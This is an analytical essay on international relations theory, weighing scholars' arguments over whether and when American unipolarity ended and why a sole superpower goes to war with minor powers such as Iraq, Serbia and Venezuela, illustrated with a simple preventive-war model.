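Monteiro and Beckley both expect a contained China to seek global military power, Monteiro because it is insecure and Beckley because it is richer and more ambitious. More years of the same American policy will therefore not settle their argument. They would expect different outcomes if the United States lifted its restrictions, but it has not done so. Even if it did and China continued to build up its military, Monteiro's theory could still hold, because he allowed that a state with inherently revisionist aims might go on arming.

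### Soft balancing and leash-slipping

Robert Pape and T. V. Paul argued in 2005 that other major powers had already begun soft balancing to restrain the United States and make its actions look illegitimate. The main example was resistance to the Iraq war at the United Nations. According to Layne, Paul expected these states not to form a military coalition as long as the United States did not threaten the sovereignty and territory of many countries. If it turned to open empire-building, he thought they would go further.

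Two replies appeared in the same journal that year. Brooks and Wohlforth argued that governments had ordinary reasons for what others called soft balancing, such as trade, regional security, domestic politics or disagreement with a particular policy. France could oppose the invasion of Iraq because it thought the invasion was a mistake, without wanting to reduce American power in general. Lieber and Alexander argued that so-called soft balancing was "identical to traditional diplomatic friction". According to Kaufman and colleagues, the critics' underlying complaint was that people who believed balancing must occur were stretching the word to cover whatever was happening.

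The critics have the stronger case. States, including allies, used diplomacy to obstruct one another long before 1991. Evidence of balancing would have to show that states object to American power itself, for example that they obstruct policies they would accept from a weaker country. Soft balancing also did little to reduce the American lead, and it did not stop the United States from invading Iraq.

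Layne proposed a different category, "leash-slipping", in which a state that does not fear an American attack still builds up its military so that it can act without the United States. He gave three examples. Between 1945 and 1948 Britain tried to lead a "third force" of western European countries and its own empire that would be equal to the United States and the Soviet Union. Its prime minister, Clement Attlee, later said that Britain needed its own atomic bomb because it could not put itself wholly in American hands. In the 1960s France under President Charles de Gaulle built an independent nuclear force and sought a defence partnership with West Germany. At the end of the 1990s the European Union began to plan its own defence policy, followed by a rapid reaction force of 60,000 soldiers.

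Leash-slipping is easier to identify than soft balancing because it involves armies and budgets. But none of the three attempts produced a new great power. Britain ran out of resources, and the Kennedy administration pressed West Germany to weaken its treaty with France. American officials also insisted that European plans not duplicate or diminish NATO. Two of the cases took place during the Cold War, when there was a second superpower, so they are better evidence about relations between a strong ally and weaker ones than about unipolarity. They do show that the United States has discouraged its allies from becoming independent, which is another reason they stayed dependent for so long.

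### Two tests against older history

The theory that states balance against the strongest comes mostly from European history between about 1500 and 1945. If balancing was peculiar to that time and place, its absence after 1991 needs less explanation. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) and the companion book by Kaufman and colleagues looked for balancing in other periods and regions. Specialists wrote eight case studies, which included Assyria and its neighbours, the Greek cities and Persia, Rome, ancient India, ancient China, the Americas before and after Columbus, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900.

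The case studies examined whether states responded to a potential hegemon by balancing, and why balancing sometimes failed. The book's conclusion compared the results with a larger data set on how many decades different systems had one, two or more leading states. The researchers found no general tendency toward balance. In China, for example, several large states competed for more than two centuries. They formed coalitions against Qin, the strongest of them, but the coalitions fell apart, and Qin had conquered all its rivals by 221 BCE.

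This is strong evidence against Waltz's claim that balance always returns. States have failed to balance even when the alternative was conquest, so it is less surprising that they didn't balance against a United States that was not trying to annex them. The ancient cases are a poorer guide to whether unipolarity lasts. Qin and Rome absorbed their rivals, which ended the system of separate states. No modern unipole could do this to a nuclear-armed country without risking its own destruction.

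In *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, Levy and Thompson (2010) studied only the last five centuries but separated the European continent from the global maritime system. Sea powers mostly want access to markets, which alarms other states less than the threat land powers pose to their neighbours' territory. They counted the coalitions that great powers formed against the leading state in each system, and found that such coalitions were common in Europe but much less so at sea. When power at sea became more concentrated, coalitions against the leader became fewer and smaller. States allied with the leading sea power more often than against it, and in larger numbers.

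These findings match the years after 1991 well, and they support the argument about geography. However, the United States is not a typical sea power, because it has kept large garrisons on other continents for decades and has invaded and occupied distant countries. The pattern of alliances would also look the same whether states joined the leading sea power because they liked its trade policy or because they feared a land power next door. Only in the second case would the pattern disappear along with the feared neighbour.

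### American coercion in 2025 and 2026

Why no coalition had formed was easier to understand while the United States treated its allies well. In 2025 it began to threaten and pressure them openly. Mohan argues that their response shows the world is still unipolar. He defines a pole as a state or bloc that can project military force worldwide, lead in technology and industry, anchor alliances, shape norms, provide public goods and absorb shocks to the system. He says only the United States can do all of these.

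Most of the large economies gave way over tariffs. The European Union accepted American terms with little protest, citing its need for American support in Ukraine. Japan agreed to invest $550 billion in the United States and to give Washington a say in how the money was spent, and South Korea made a similar promise. In January 2025, India's foreign minister spoke of the emergence of "real multipolarity", in a speech quoted by the research centre CIRSD. Later that year, the United States imposed a 25 percent tariff on India and added another 25 percent because India bought Russian oil. India refused many American demands but avoided a public quarrel.

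China was the exception. It restricted exports of rare-earth elements, which American manufacturers need for many advanced components, and the United States agreed to de-escalate the tariff war. Theories of balancing explain little about this kind of leverage. China needed only to control a supply that its opponent could not quickly replace, without forming an alliance or building a larger navy.

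Military action produced even less resistance. When American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, China and Russia condemned the operation but did nothing more. President Trump also demanded ownership of Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, a NATO ally. Paul had said that territorial threats to many countries would push other states into a military coalition. The demand for Greenland came closer to that condition than the Iraq war did, but it concerned one territory, and no coalition had formed by the middle of 2026.

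Mohan thinks that the spread of power to more countries has made a coalition harder to organize. This adds to the free-riding problem, since more states can wait for someone else to act. The BRICS group, which began with Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, has admitted several new members, but they include rivals such as Iran and Saudi Arabia. Most of them also want to do business with the United States.

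Giorgi Gvalia and Bidzina Lebanidze (2026) disagree, arguing in *The Unipolar Delusion* that unipolarity is over and that American leaders have not adjusted. Their main example is the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, a route for much of the world's oil, and American partners in the Gulf began to hedge after Iranian forces attacked them. The United States moved missile defences from South Korea to the Gulf and used up cruise missiles it had intended for the Pacific. Gvalia and Lebanidze argue that such mistakes do the leading power little harm in a unipolar world because no rival is strong enough to exploit them, but that China is now strong enough to do so.

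The war shows that American power has limits, and the loss of missiles in the Pacific would matter in a crisis over Taiwan, but the war is not evidence of balancing. The Gulf states looked for other partners without joining an alliance against the United States, and Gvalia and Lebanidze concede that, as Mohan argues, there may not yet be a rival able to stop it.

Allied governments have done more to reduce their dependence on the United States than to oppose its policies. Canada signed trade agreements with China and Indonesia and resumed talks with India. Japan raised its defence spending to 2 percent of output, and NATO members promised to reach 5 percent by 2035. The spending increases could be leash-slipping on a larger scale than de Gaulle managed, or they could be obedience to American demands that allies spend more. Budgets alone can't settle which it is, but it will be easier to tell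 when European governments decide whether to build their own command, intelligence and transport systems or keep relying on American ones.

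## How long unipolarity lasted

Scholars have argued since the 2008 financial crisis about whether unipolarity has ended. Some say it ended with that crisis, others in the mid-2010s or with Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and some say it has not ended. Mohan thought in 2026 that the world was still unipolar, while Gvalia and Lebanidze thought it no longer was. Scholars disagree partly because they measure power differently, and partly because they have different views on how close to the leader a second state must come to count as a pole.

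### Economic measures

There are two common ways to compare American and Chinese output. One converts Chinese output into dollars at the market exchange rate. The other, purchasing power parity, values both countries' goods at common prices, so a haircut counts the same in Chengdu as in Chicago. At market rates, American output in 2025 was $30.5 trillion and Chinese output was $19.2 trillion, according to Statistics Times. At common prices, Chinese output was $40.7 trillion. (The World Bank figures in DCReport's *U.S. Ranks #2 as China Pulls Ahead* are slightly higher for both countries, but the ratio is almost the same.) In the projections for 2026 in Statistics Times (2026), American output is $11.2 trillion higher than China's at market rates and $11.7 trillion lower at common prices.

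The choice also affects how much seems to have changed since the 1990s. At common prices, China's output passed that of the United States around the mid-2010s, according to a chart in Our World in Data's *Data update*. *The World in PPP* (2026), from the Indian prime minister's economic advisers (EAC-PM), ranks the United States second. But at market rates, the United States still produced about 26 percent of world output in 2025, based on the world total in the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026). Its share was about the same in 2006, when few people doubted that the world was unipolar.

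Neither method is entirely correct, because a government pays domestic prices for soldiers and home-built ships but world prices for oil and foreign components.

Some scholars prefer an index, such as the one from the Correlates of War project, a long-running collection of data on states and their wars. It averages each country's share of six world totals: population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy use, military personnel and military spending. China already ranked first on this index before the 2008 crisis, when almost nobody thought it was stronger than the United States. Most of the components grow with population and heavy industry, and none measures technology directly. Brooks and Wohlforth argue that widely used indexes failed to show the decline of Soviet power in the 1980s because they ignored the growing importance of technology and economic globalization.

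Beckley tries to correct for size by multiplying a country's output by its output per head. His reasoning is that a poor, populous country uses up much of what it produces on feeding and governing its own people, so less is left over for competing with other states. If *Y* is output and *N* is population, the score is

*Y* × (*Y* ÷ *N*) = *Y*² ÷ *N*.

Beckley's measure of power multiplies a country's output by its output per head. At common prices, American output in 2025 was $30.5 trillion, or $89,105 per head, and Chinese output was $40.7 trillion, or $28,978 per head. With output in trillions of dollars, the American score is about 2.72 million and the Chinese score about 1.18 million. China therefore produced a third more than the United States but had only 43 percent of its power on this measure. Because China has about 4.1 times as many people, it would need √4.1 times the American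 output, or roughly twice as much, to draw level.

| Measure | Year | China as a percentage of the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Output at common prices | 2025 | 133 |
| Output at market rates | 2025 | 63 |
| Output × output per head, common prices | 2025 | 43 |
| Military spending | 2025 | 35 |
| "Inclusive wealth" | 2010 | 22 |
| Output × output per head, market rates | 2025 | 10 |

Inclusive wealth is a United Nations estimate of a country's stock of buildings and machines, skills and health, and natural resources. Brooks and Wohlforth prefer it to output, which covers only what a country produces in a year and leaves out damage to the environment. When the Chinese government tried to deduct the cost of pollution from its growth in 2004, the rate fell from 10 percent to about 7.

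Beckley is right that a billion poor people do not make a superpower, but his reasoning does not require output and output per head to count equally. A country can also concentrate its resources. The Soviet Union was much poorer per head than the United States and still competed with it for four decades.

### Military measures

SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm institute that compiles the most widely used figures on military spending, put American spending in 2025 at $954 billion, a third of the world total, and estimated China's at $336 billion. The United States spent 2.8 times as much as China, down from 3.2 times in 2024. Much of that fall occurred because Congress approved no new military aid to Ukraine in 2025, and SIPRI counts such aid as spending by the donor. A SIPRI researcher quoted in Asia-Pacific Defence Reporter expects American spending to recover, since Congress has approved more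 than $1 trillion for 2026. The trend over a decade is more informative. Between 2016 and 2025, Chinese spending grew by 62 percent in real terms and American spending by 11 percent, which implies a ratio of about four to one in 2016.

These comparisons use market exchange rates. Adjusting China's military budget by the purchasing power rate for its whole economy would raise it to about $710 billion, and the United States would be spending only a third more. That adjustment probably overstates what China's budget can buy, because soldiers may be cheaper there but a new jet engine is hard to develop anywhere.

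A country's forces also depend on what it has bought over decades. Brooks and Wohlforth calculate that between 2000 and 2014 the United States spent $8.7 trillion on defence and China $1.5 trillion. They also count the equipment a country needs to fight far from home, such as aircraft carriers, nuclear attack submarines, satellites, transport aircraft and aerial tankers. The list comes mostly from the political scientist Barry Posen, who argued that American power rests on "command of the commons", meaning the open sea, space and the air above 15,000 feet. In data from 2013 and 2014, the American lead in this equipment was even larger than the lead in spending.

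China has acquired a lot of military equipment since then. According to SIPRI, its H-20 strategic bomber reached initial operational capability in 2025, and China tested prototypes of two new combat aircraft. China remains much weaker than the United States at fighting in distant regions, but a count from 2014 does not measure the current gap.

### 2008, the mid-2010s or 2022

Layne announced the end of unipolarity in his 2012 article *This Time It's Real*. He argued that the financial crisis had shown how much wealth and power had moved from the West to Asia, and had raised doubts about whether the United States could still afford its position. He saw the direction of change earlier than many of his colleagues. But China's output at market exchange rates was only about 40 percent of America's in 2010, and the American share of world output has held up better than he expected. His date is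 hard to defend unless a large, fast-growing economy is enough to make a state a pole.

The case for dating the end of unipolarity to the mid-2010s is stronger. China overtook the United States in output measured at common prices, Russia seized Crimea in 2014, and China was asserting itself in the South China Sea. Vladimir Putin declared in May 2014 that the unipolar model had failed, and Xi Jinping spoke that November of a trend towards multipolarity. These speeches are weak evidence, because both men wanted American dominance to end and politicians in Europe and Asia had been saying similar things since the 1990s.

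Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 showed that it was willing to defy the United States, but not that it had become much stronger. Dating the end of unipolarity to that year treats the invasion as proof that the United States could no longer prevent a war of conquest in Europe, even though it had no treaty obligation to defend Ukraine. Nor has the war made Russia look like a great power. Toft (2025), in *From Unipolarity to Bipolarity*, points out that Russia has struggled to win even though Ukraine's prewar economy and military budget were only about a tenth the size of Russia's.

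### Why wealth takes so long to become military power

In *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers in the Twenty-First Century* (2016), Brooks and Wohlforth argued that the United States would remain the only superpower for decades, even if China's economy caught up. They reasoned that China was much further behind the leader in technology than earlier rising states had been, that the military gap was also larger, and that it had become much harder to turn economic resources into modern forces.

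In the 1930s, Germany needed only a few years to go from largely disarmed to strong enough to conquer most of Europe. Weapons have since become much more complicated. Developing an aerospace vehicle took about five years in the 1960s and ten in the 1990s, and by the 2010s a combat aircraft took 15 to 20. Britain expected to need up to 17 years for its next nuclear-armed submarine, even with American help. China could build attack submarines roughly as good as those the United States built in the 1950s, and it still relied on Russian engines for its fighters. A country must also learn to use its weapons together, which requires junior officers to make decisions that China's centralized armed forces reserved for their superiors.

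Brooks and Wohlforth also thought the word "unipolarity" was too blunt to describe this change, since people using it can say only that everything has changed or that nothing has. They proposed stages instead. A great power becomes an "emerging potential superpower" when its economy is large enough to compete, and a "potential superpower" when it also has the technology. It becomes a superpower only when it has acquired the necessary forces and learned to use them. They put China at the "emerging" stage and suggested watching whether it could mass-produce good jet engines and build quiet submarines.

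This is the best argument for a late end date, and it corrects a weakness in Monteiro's definition. They point out that Monteiro would have to call the world unipolar even if China's economy were ten times as large as America's, as long as China chose not to build a global military. But their argument applies less to a war near China's coast because, as they acknowledge, China has advanced fastest in weapons that are easier to master, such as missiles. The United States could therefore remain the only superpower and still face a Chinese challenge in the Taiwan Strait.

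### The replies to "The Myth of Multipolarity"

Brooks and Wohlforth restated their case in *The Myth of Multipolarity* (2023), but conceded that the system was now only "partially" unipolar, because the American lead was smaller than in the "total" unipolarity after the Soviet collapse. Shifrinson (2023), in *The Long Unipolar Moment?*, objected that they expected a pole to be roughly equal to the leader, when historical great powers often were not. Austria-Hungary and Russia were technologically backward in 1914, and the Soviet Union never matched American technology. In his view, a pole needs only enough "good enough" equipment to influence major decisions and fight well. He added that if the United States still dominated the world alone, American officials would not be recruiting India and Japan against China, or worrying about whether they could meet their commitments in Asia, Europe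 and the Middle East at once.

Brooks and Wohlforth answered that by this standard Ukraine would be a pole, and so would Iran and North Korea in the 1990s. The United States faced constraints even at the height of its power, when allies refused to join the invasion of Iraq. Brooks and Wohlforth are right that Shifrinson's threshold is too low to distinguish one period from another. But his historical examples are still a problem for their argument, because a definition that makes China too weak to be a pole might also exclude the Soviet Union, in which case the Cold War would not have been bipolar.

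The other critics in the exchange mostly accepted the figures but questioned their importance. Anne-Marie Slaughter, a former head of policy planning at the State Department, argued that the European Union should count as a pole because its economy was nearly as large as China's and its members together spent almost as much on defence. Brooks and Wohlforth replied that its members cannot act together quickly enough in a crisis. Bilahari Kausikan, a former Singaporean diplomat, thought that control over supply chains and other critical resources now mattered as much as armies. Robert Keohane, a political scientist at Princeton, said that a war between the United States and China was more likely to result from an escalating dispute than from a change in the balance of power. Keohane's point challenges both sides, because the number of poles may matter less to the risk of war over Taiwan than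 how the two governments handle a crisis.

### The case for bipolarity

Jennifer Lind's 2024 study, which Toft relies on, uses a better historical method than Shifrinson's. Lind took the states that scholars agree were great powers, measured how far each lagged behind the leading state of its time, and used the results as thresholds. China meets them, with output at common prices that is 133 percent of America's, or 42 percent after an adjustment for output per head, and military spending that is about a third of America's. Russia falls short, with a fifth of American output and 8.8 percent of American military spending, and India, Japan and Germany spend too little on their armed forces. Toft concludes that the world became bipolar in the late 2010s. He also cites Øystein Tunsjø's finding that China has come much closer to the United States than the Soviet Union ever did.

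Lind's approach prevents people from adjusting the definition to get the answer they want about China but, as Toft admits, it doesn't measure technology well. If Brooks and Wohlforth are right that advanced weapons are now much harder to build and use, a share of the leader's resources that was enough in 1914 may not be enough today. So the dispute depends less on the size of China's economy than on how quickly China can master the most difficult weapons, and its progress since 2016 suggests it may do so sooner than Brooks and Wohlforth expected.

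### Why the date matters

The end date determines which wars count as evidence. If unipolarity ended in 2008, the NATO intervention in Libya in 2011 and the seizure of Crimea do not count. If it ended in the late 2010s, those two count but the invasion of Ukraine in 2022 does not. If it has not ended, all three count, and so does the American and Israeli war against Iran in 2026.

The date unipolarity ended matters most for interpreting Russia's invasion of Ukraine. If the invasion happened under unipolarity, a sole superpower failed to prevent a very large war in Europe. This would not refute Wohlforth's main claim, because Russia did not attack the United States or one of its treaty allies, and he had said his argument applied less strongly to such wars. But it would weaken his reply to Monteiro that the years since 1990 compare well with any other period. If the invasion happened after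 unipolarity ended, it supports Wohlforth's argument, since the peace broke down once the American lead had shrunk. Toft expects a change in the number of poles to disrupt old rivalries and alliances over roughly a decade, which would make the invasion part of the transition.

Brooks and Wohlforth take a position between these two. They say that Russia and China would not challenge the status quo under total unipolarity but are prepared to test the United States now that its lead is smaller. Their argument explains China's behaviour better than Russia's. Their 2016 article puts Russian military spending in 2014 at 14 percent of the American level, above Lind's 8.8 percent. Exchange rates distort such comparisons, but there is little sign that Russia was catching up with the United States before it invaded Ukraine. Even if unipolarity had not ended, Russia could have invaded because it expected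 China to tie up American attention and resources, or because it cared more about Ukraine than the United States did.

Anyone who dates the end of unipolarity by the invasion cannot also use the invasion to test whether unipolarity keeps the peace. The date has to come from measures of power chosen before looking at the wars, and the right measure depends on the claim being tested. Global power projection suits Monteiro's claim about attacks on weak states, and by that measure unipolarity has not clearly ended. For Wohlforth's claim that no major power would risk fighting the United States, the balance of forces in East Asia matters more, and the American lead there had narrowed considerably by the late 2010s.

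## Why a sole superpower fights minor powers

Between 1991 and 2003, the United States went to war with Iraq, Yugoslavia, Afghanistan and Iraq again. In January 2026 it attacked Venezuela and captured its president. None of these countries had nuclear weapons, and none had an ally willing and able to defend it. Monteiro attributes this pattern to the distribution of power. When there is only one great power, weak states that distrust it have reason to arm themselves or test how much it will tolerate, and it has reason to stop them by force.

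### Extreme self-help

When there are several great powers, a dispute between one of them and a small country tends to draw in the others. During the Cold War, a small country opposed to the United States could seek Soviet help, and attacking that country carried some risk of a Soviet response. This gave the small country some protection, but it made small disputes more dangerous for everyone else. In a unipolar world, the small country has no second great power to turn to. Russia and China might sell it weapons or take its side at the United Nations, but they have little capacity to defend a distant country, and Monteiro expects them to accommodate the unipole most of the time.

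Most minor powers also accommodate the unipole, but doing so is riskier for them because they have no nuclear weapons. They cannot defend themselves if the unipole later turns against them, so some decide not to depend on its goodwill.

Monteiro only partly explains which minor powers resist. A unipole that wants influence in a region needs allies there, and those allies have local enemies. A government whose main rival has American protection has less to lose if the existing order breaks down, so it will take bigger risks to change it. He compares this with Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 and the Egyptian and Syrian attack on Israel in 1973, when the attackers knew they were weaker but found the situation intolerable. Both attacks predate unipolarity, so they show how desperate governments behave but not that unipolarity makes them desperate. In the 2015 roundtable by Wohlforth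 and colleagues, Taliaferro objected that ideology and domestic politics also affect which governments resist. Monteiro agreed, and said he had left them out to keep the theory simple. The theory can therefore explain why a unipole will have some enemies among minor powers, but not why Iraq was one of them and Egypt was not.

He calls the position of these states "extreme self-help". They have no higher authority to protect them, cannot be sure what others intend, are too weak to deter a great power, and have no great power to ally with. Minor powers have always faced the first three conditions. Only the lack of any possible great-power sponsor is specific to unipolarity, so his claim that unipolarity itself causes these wars depends on how much protection sponsors used to give.

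### Four paths to war

The unipole's strategy determines how a dispute with such a state begins. Under defensive dominance, the unipole tries to preserve existing borders, other countries' alignments and the global distribution of power. Under offensive dominance, it tries to change at least one of these in its own favour. A unipole can follow different strategies in different regions. According to Monteiro, the United States practised defensive dominance in most of the world in the 1990s. It switched to offensive dominance in the Middle East from late 2001 to 2005 but kept the same strategy in Europe and East Asia. He describes two paths to war under each strategy, and the last column of the table below gives the closest case for each path.

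| Unipole's strategy | What starts the dispute | How war follows | Closest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive dominance | A minor power arms because it fears a later attack | The unipole attacks before the arms are ready | No war in the 1990s |
| Defensive dominance | A minor power makes a small change to the status quo | The unipole demands that it reverse the change, and it refuses | Kuwait 1991, Kosovo 1999 |
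| Offensive dominance | The unipole makes a demand that threatens a minor power's survival | The minor power refuses, and the unipole attacks | Afghanistan 2001, Venezuela 2026 |
| Offensive dominance | A minor power arms because the unipole is already revising the status quo | The unipole attacks before the arms are ready | Iraq 2003 |

Monteiro also claims, more surprisingly, that a unipole can end up at war even if it is content with the world as it is. A minor power in extreme self-help will improve its ordinary defences, prepare to fight in ways that offset the unipole's strengths, and perhaps try to build nuclear weapons. The unipole would then find it harder to get its way, permanently so if the minor power built a bomb. Neighbouring countries might arm in response, which would force the unipole to spend more or accept a narrower lead. The unipole might also worry that a hostile new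 nuclear state would encourage others to balance against it. So it demands that the minor power stop. The minor power would probably lose a war over this demand, but giving in would certainly leave it defenceless, so it may choose to fight.

A minor power can also test the unipole with what the strategist Thomas Schelling called "salami tactics", changing the status quo in small steps and hoping the unipole will consider no single step worth a war. It may misjudge which step the unipole will fight over. By then the minor power will find it hard to back down, because a government that gives way once can expect further demands.

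Under offensive dominance, the unipole itself wants to change the status quo. Monteiro expects it to seize territory only rarely, because nationalism makes conquered people hard to rule. More often, it will try to change a country's alignment or reduce its power. A state that sets out to replace other governments will unsurprisingly get into wars. Monteiro made a similar point against Beckley and Layne in 2015, writing that it is somewhat trivial to derive conflict from the assumption that states want to revise the status quo. His account of offensive dominance is therefore only as strong as his explanation of why a unipole would choose it. He argues that a unipole faces few constraints and is tempted to get as much as it can from its advantage.

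### Why the two sides cannot make a deal

Two states that agree on who would win a war may still fail to reach a settlement if one of them is about to grow stronger.

Suppose a unipole and a minor power dispute a stake that is worth 1 in each of two periods. A war now would settle both periods. The unipole would win with probability *p* and pay a cost *c*. If it does not fight, the minor power arms, and the unipole can then expect only *q* in the second period. The unipole values the second period at a fraction *d* of the first. Even if the minor power offers it the entire stake today, the unipole prefers war when

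(1 + *d*)*p* − *c* > 1 + *dq*.

The left side is what the unipole expects from war, and the right side is the best peace it can hope for. With *p* = 0.95, *d* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.2, peace is worth 1 + 0.18 = 1.18 and fighting is worth 1.805 minus the cost of war, so the unipole attacks if war costs less than 0.625. If war costs 0.3, for example, fighting is worth 1.505 and the unipole attacks. If war costs 0.7, fighting is worth 1.105 and the unipole accepts a stronger opponent.

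War is wasteful even when the unipole prefers it. The stake is worth 1.9 over the two periods. Because the unipole would lose 0.3 by fighting, it would accept any peace that gave it at least 1.505, leaving up to 0.395 for the minor power. The minor power can expect no more than 0.095 from war, even before subtracting its own losses. Both would therefore be better off if the minor power could bind itself not to arm. But once the second period arrives, arms raise its expected share from 0.05 to 0.8, so the unipole has no reason to believe a promise not to acquire them. Nor could the unipole be held to a promise never to exploit the minor power's weakness while it can expect to win 95 percent of the time. The minor power's best protection is therefore to arm, which gives the unipole its reason to attack.

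A great-power sponsor would change the result by raising the unipole's expected losses from war. Suppose the war itself would bring losses of 0.3, but a sponsor adds a 10 percent chance of a wider war with further losses of 4. The expected losses rise to 0.3 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.7, and the unipole no longer attacks.

### Kuwait and Kosovo

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. The United States assembled a coalition and obtained UN authorization to use force if Iraq had not withdrawn by 15 January 1991. The coalition attacked two days after the deadline and expelled the Iraqi army in six weeks. Monteiro argues that Saddam Hussein misjudged what the United States would tolerate. The mistake was easy to make, because American leaders were undecided themselves, and the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, reportedly persuaded President George H. W. Bush to use force.

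Monteiro also argues that the war was possible because the Soviet Union was in retreat. Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, complained afterwards that "we don't have a patron anymore". This is good evidence that Iraqi leaders felt the loss of a sponsor, although a defeated government has reason to blame others. It is weaker evidence that extreme self-help caused the invasion. Iraq annexed a whole country rather than making a small gain, and Monteiro does not show that it did so to protect itself from the United States. The lack of a sponsor better explains why the United States was free to respond than why Iraq invaded.

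In March 1999, Serbian forces were using increasing violence in Kosovo, a province of Yugoslavia, and Serbian leaders rejected an agreement that would have restored the province's autonomy and brought in NATO peacekeepers. NATO then bombed Yugoslavia for nine weeks before offering a compromise, which the Serbian leaders accepted. They had counted on Russia to make NATO stop, but on 6 May Russia agreed on a peace plan with the Group of Seven, and it later pressed Serbia to accept NATO's terms. Although Russia was a major power with thousands of nuclear weapons, it could not protect Serbia as a great-power sponsor might have.

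The rest of the case is harder to fit into the theory because, by Monteiro's definition of the status quo, it is not obvious which side was trying to change it. Monteiro treats this part as defensive dominance, with Serbia as the state that tested the limits. But Serbia was using violence inside Yugoslavia's own borders, and NATO was demanding to station troops there.

Monteiro also argues that a unipole busy with one war is less able to prevent others. In May 1999, while NATO was bombing Yugoslavia, India discovered that Pakistani forces had crossed into Indian-controlled Kashmir, which led to the Kargil War. He acknowledges that Pakistan had started planning the operation years earlier and that the timing might be a coincidence.

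### Afghanistan and Iraq

Monteiro counts the war in Afghanistan as offensive dominance because the United States overthrew the Taliban government. But the United States attacked because the Taliban had sheltered al-Qaeda, which killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States on 11 September 2001, and refused to hand over its leaders. This had little to do with extreme self-help, since the Taliban were not building forces that could have deterred an American attack. Almost any American government would have responded with force, although one that still had a Soviet rival might have hesitated to invade a country on the Soviet border. Wohlforth found it hard to connect Monteiro's logic to what the Taliban, al-Qaeda and the Bush White House did. Monteiro said in 2015 that his theory covers terrorist groups only if they capture a state, which al-Qaeda had not done.

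The 2003 invasion of Iraq fits best, and Monteiro himself cited it in 2015 as an example of his argument about nuclear weapons. The Bush administration wanted to replace Saddam with a friendly government and was convinced that Iraq would soon have nuclear weapons. Saddam refused to back down. He expected France or Russia to prevent the war or, if they failed, American losses to turn public opinion against it. France, Russia and China opposed UN authorization but did little else, and the invading forces overthrew him in three weeks.

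They found no weapons of mass destruction. Saddam had grudgingly stopped his nuclear programme when UN sanctions after the 1991 war cut off the materials he needed. The commitment problem can still apply, because it depends on what the unipole believes. Suppose, in the two-period example, that the unipole is unsure whether the minor power will arm, and that it expects 0.95 in the second period if the minor power does not. If war costs 0.3, the unipole attacks only when it puts the chance of arming above 52 percent. If it comes to see an armed opponent as more dangerous, so that *q* falls from 0.2 to 0, that threshold drops to 41 percent, even though it has learned nothing new about what the minor power is doing. Monteiro and Alexandre Debs gave a similar explanation for the Iraq war, arguing that after the September 11 attacks the United States would tolerate less uncertainty about whether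 Iraq was developing nuclear weapons.

Taliaferro pointed out that Iraq was in deep decline by 2003 while Iran was growing stronger, so a government that feared future shifts in power had more reason to attack Iran. Monteiro thought his variables were enough for a short account of the record but welcomed a fuller one that included the policy and ideological preferences of particular American groups. Without those preferences, it is hard to explain why the United States chose Iraq.

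### Venezuela

On 3 January 2026, American forces struck targets across Venezuela and captured President Nicolás Maduro and his wife, Cilia Flores, whom they took to New York to face drug-trafficking and weapons charges. In the preceding months, the United States had attacked boats it accused of carrying drugs, seized ships carrying Venezuelan oil under sanctions, and destroyed a port facility with a drone (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Capture of Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro*, 2026). Venezuelan officials said at least 24 of their security officers had died (OPB, *At least 24 Venezuelan security officers killed in US operation*, 2026). They said civilians had also died, while Trump said some Americans were injured but none killed (Michigan Public, 2026).

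Trump announced that the United States would run Venezuela "for a period of time", according to WHYY's *What we know about a U.S. strike that captured Venezuela's Maduro*. But Maduro's vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president and soon began to cooperate with Washington. On 18 November the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said in Caracas that the two countries would resume military ties, including joint training and intelligence sharing. He called Venezuela "a compliant security partner", according to PBS News' *Hegseth announces U.S. and Venezuela deal to reestablish military ties* (2026), and praised an agreement that gives the United States control of some of Venezuela's oil reserves.

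This is a clear case of offensive dominance. The United States used force against a minor power and changed its alignment within a year. In 2011 Monteiro named Venezuela as one of the few recalcitrant minor powers in the Americas. He thought such states had to be especially careful about nuclear weapons, since any attempt to build them would invite an American strike. The United States attacked Venezuela even though it never built any.

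The preventive-war inequality cannot explain this. If the minor power is not going to become stronger, *q* equals *p*, and the condition for war reduces to *p* − *c* > 1, which is impossible because *p* is a probability and war has a cost. A unipole that could get the whole stake peacefully would never fight for it. More likely, the United States wanted something Maduro would not give. A president can offer oil contracts or help against drug traffickers, but he has little reason to accept a deal that ends with his own trial. Rodríguez's later concessions are consistent with this, although she may also have made them because she had seen what happened to Maduro.

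Of the five cases, only Iraq in 2003 closely matches the commitment problem, but in all five the target lacked a sponsor able to protect it. The record therefore supports Monteiro's claim about opportunity much better than his claim about preventive motives.

### What a sponsor was worth

Beckley argued in the roundtable by Wohlforth and colleagues that the problem Monteiro described arises between any strong state and any weak one. A minor power with a powerful enemy has reason to seek nuclear weapons however many great powers there are, and a great power always has trouble making a believable promise not to attack it. Only some minor powers received security guarantees during the Cold War, and most of those that did still considered nuclear weapons because they feared their protector would abandon them. Both superpowers also routinely clashed with minor powers.

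He added that a unipole has less reason to care about such countries. When two great powers compete everywhere, a small state's defiance can damage one power's prestige and credibility and benefit the other. A unipole has no great-power rival, so defiance matters less to it, and it can more credibly promise to leave the small state alone.

Monteiro replied that commitment problems always exist but are worse in some situations. Without a possible sponsor, a minor power gains more security from a nuclear weapon, so its promise not to build one is less believable. The unipole no longer has to fear that a small war will become a great-power war, so its promise not to attack is less believable too.

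To include both effects in the two-period example, let the stake be worth *s* in each period instead of 1. With the other values unchanged, the unipole prefers war when *c* < 0.625*s*. Monteiro argues that unipolarity lowers *c*, the expected cost of war, and Beckley argues that it lowers *s*. If the disappearance of a rival cuts *c* from 0.7 to 0.3, the unipole will attack where it would not have before, unless *s* also falls below 0.48. With these numbers, Beckley is right only if small countries lose more than half their importance to the unipole. Neither estimated *c* or *s*, and the real values surely differ from one country to another.

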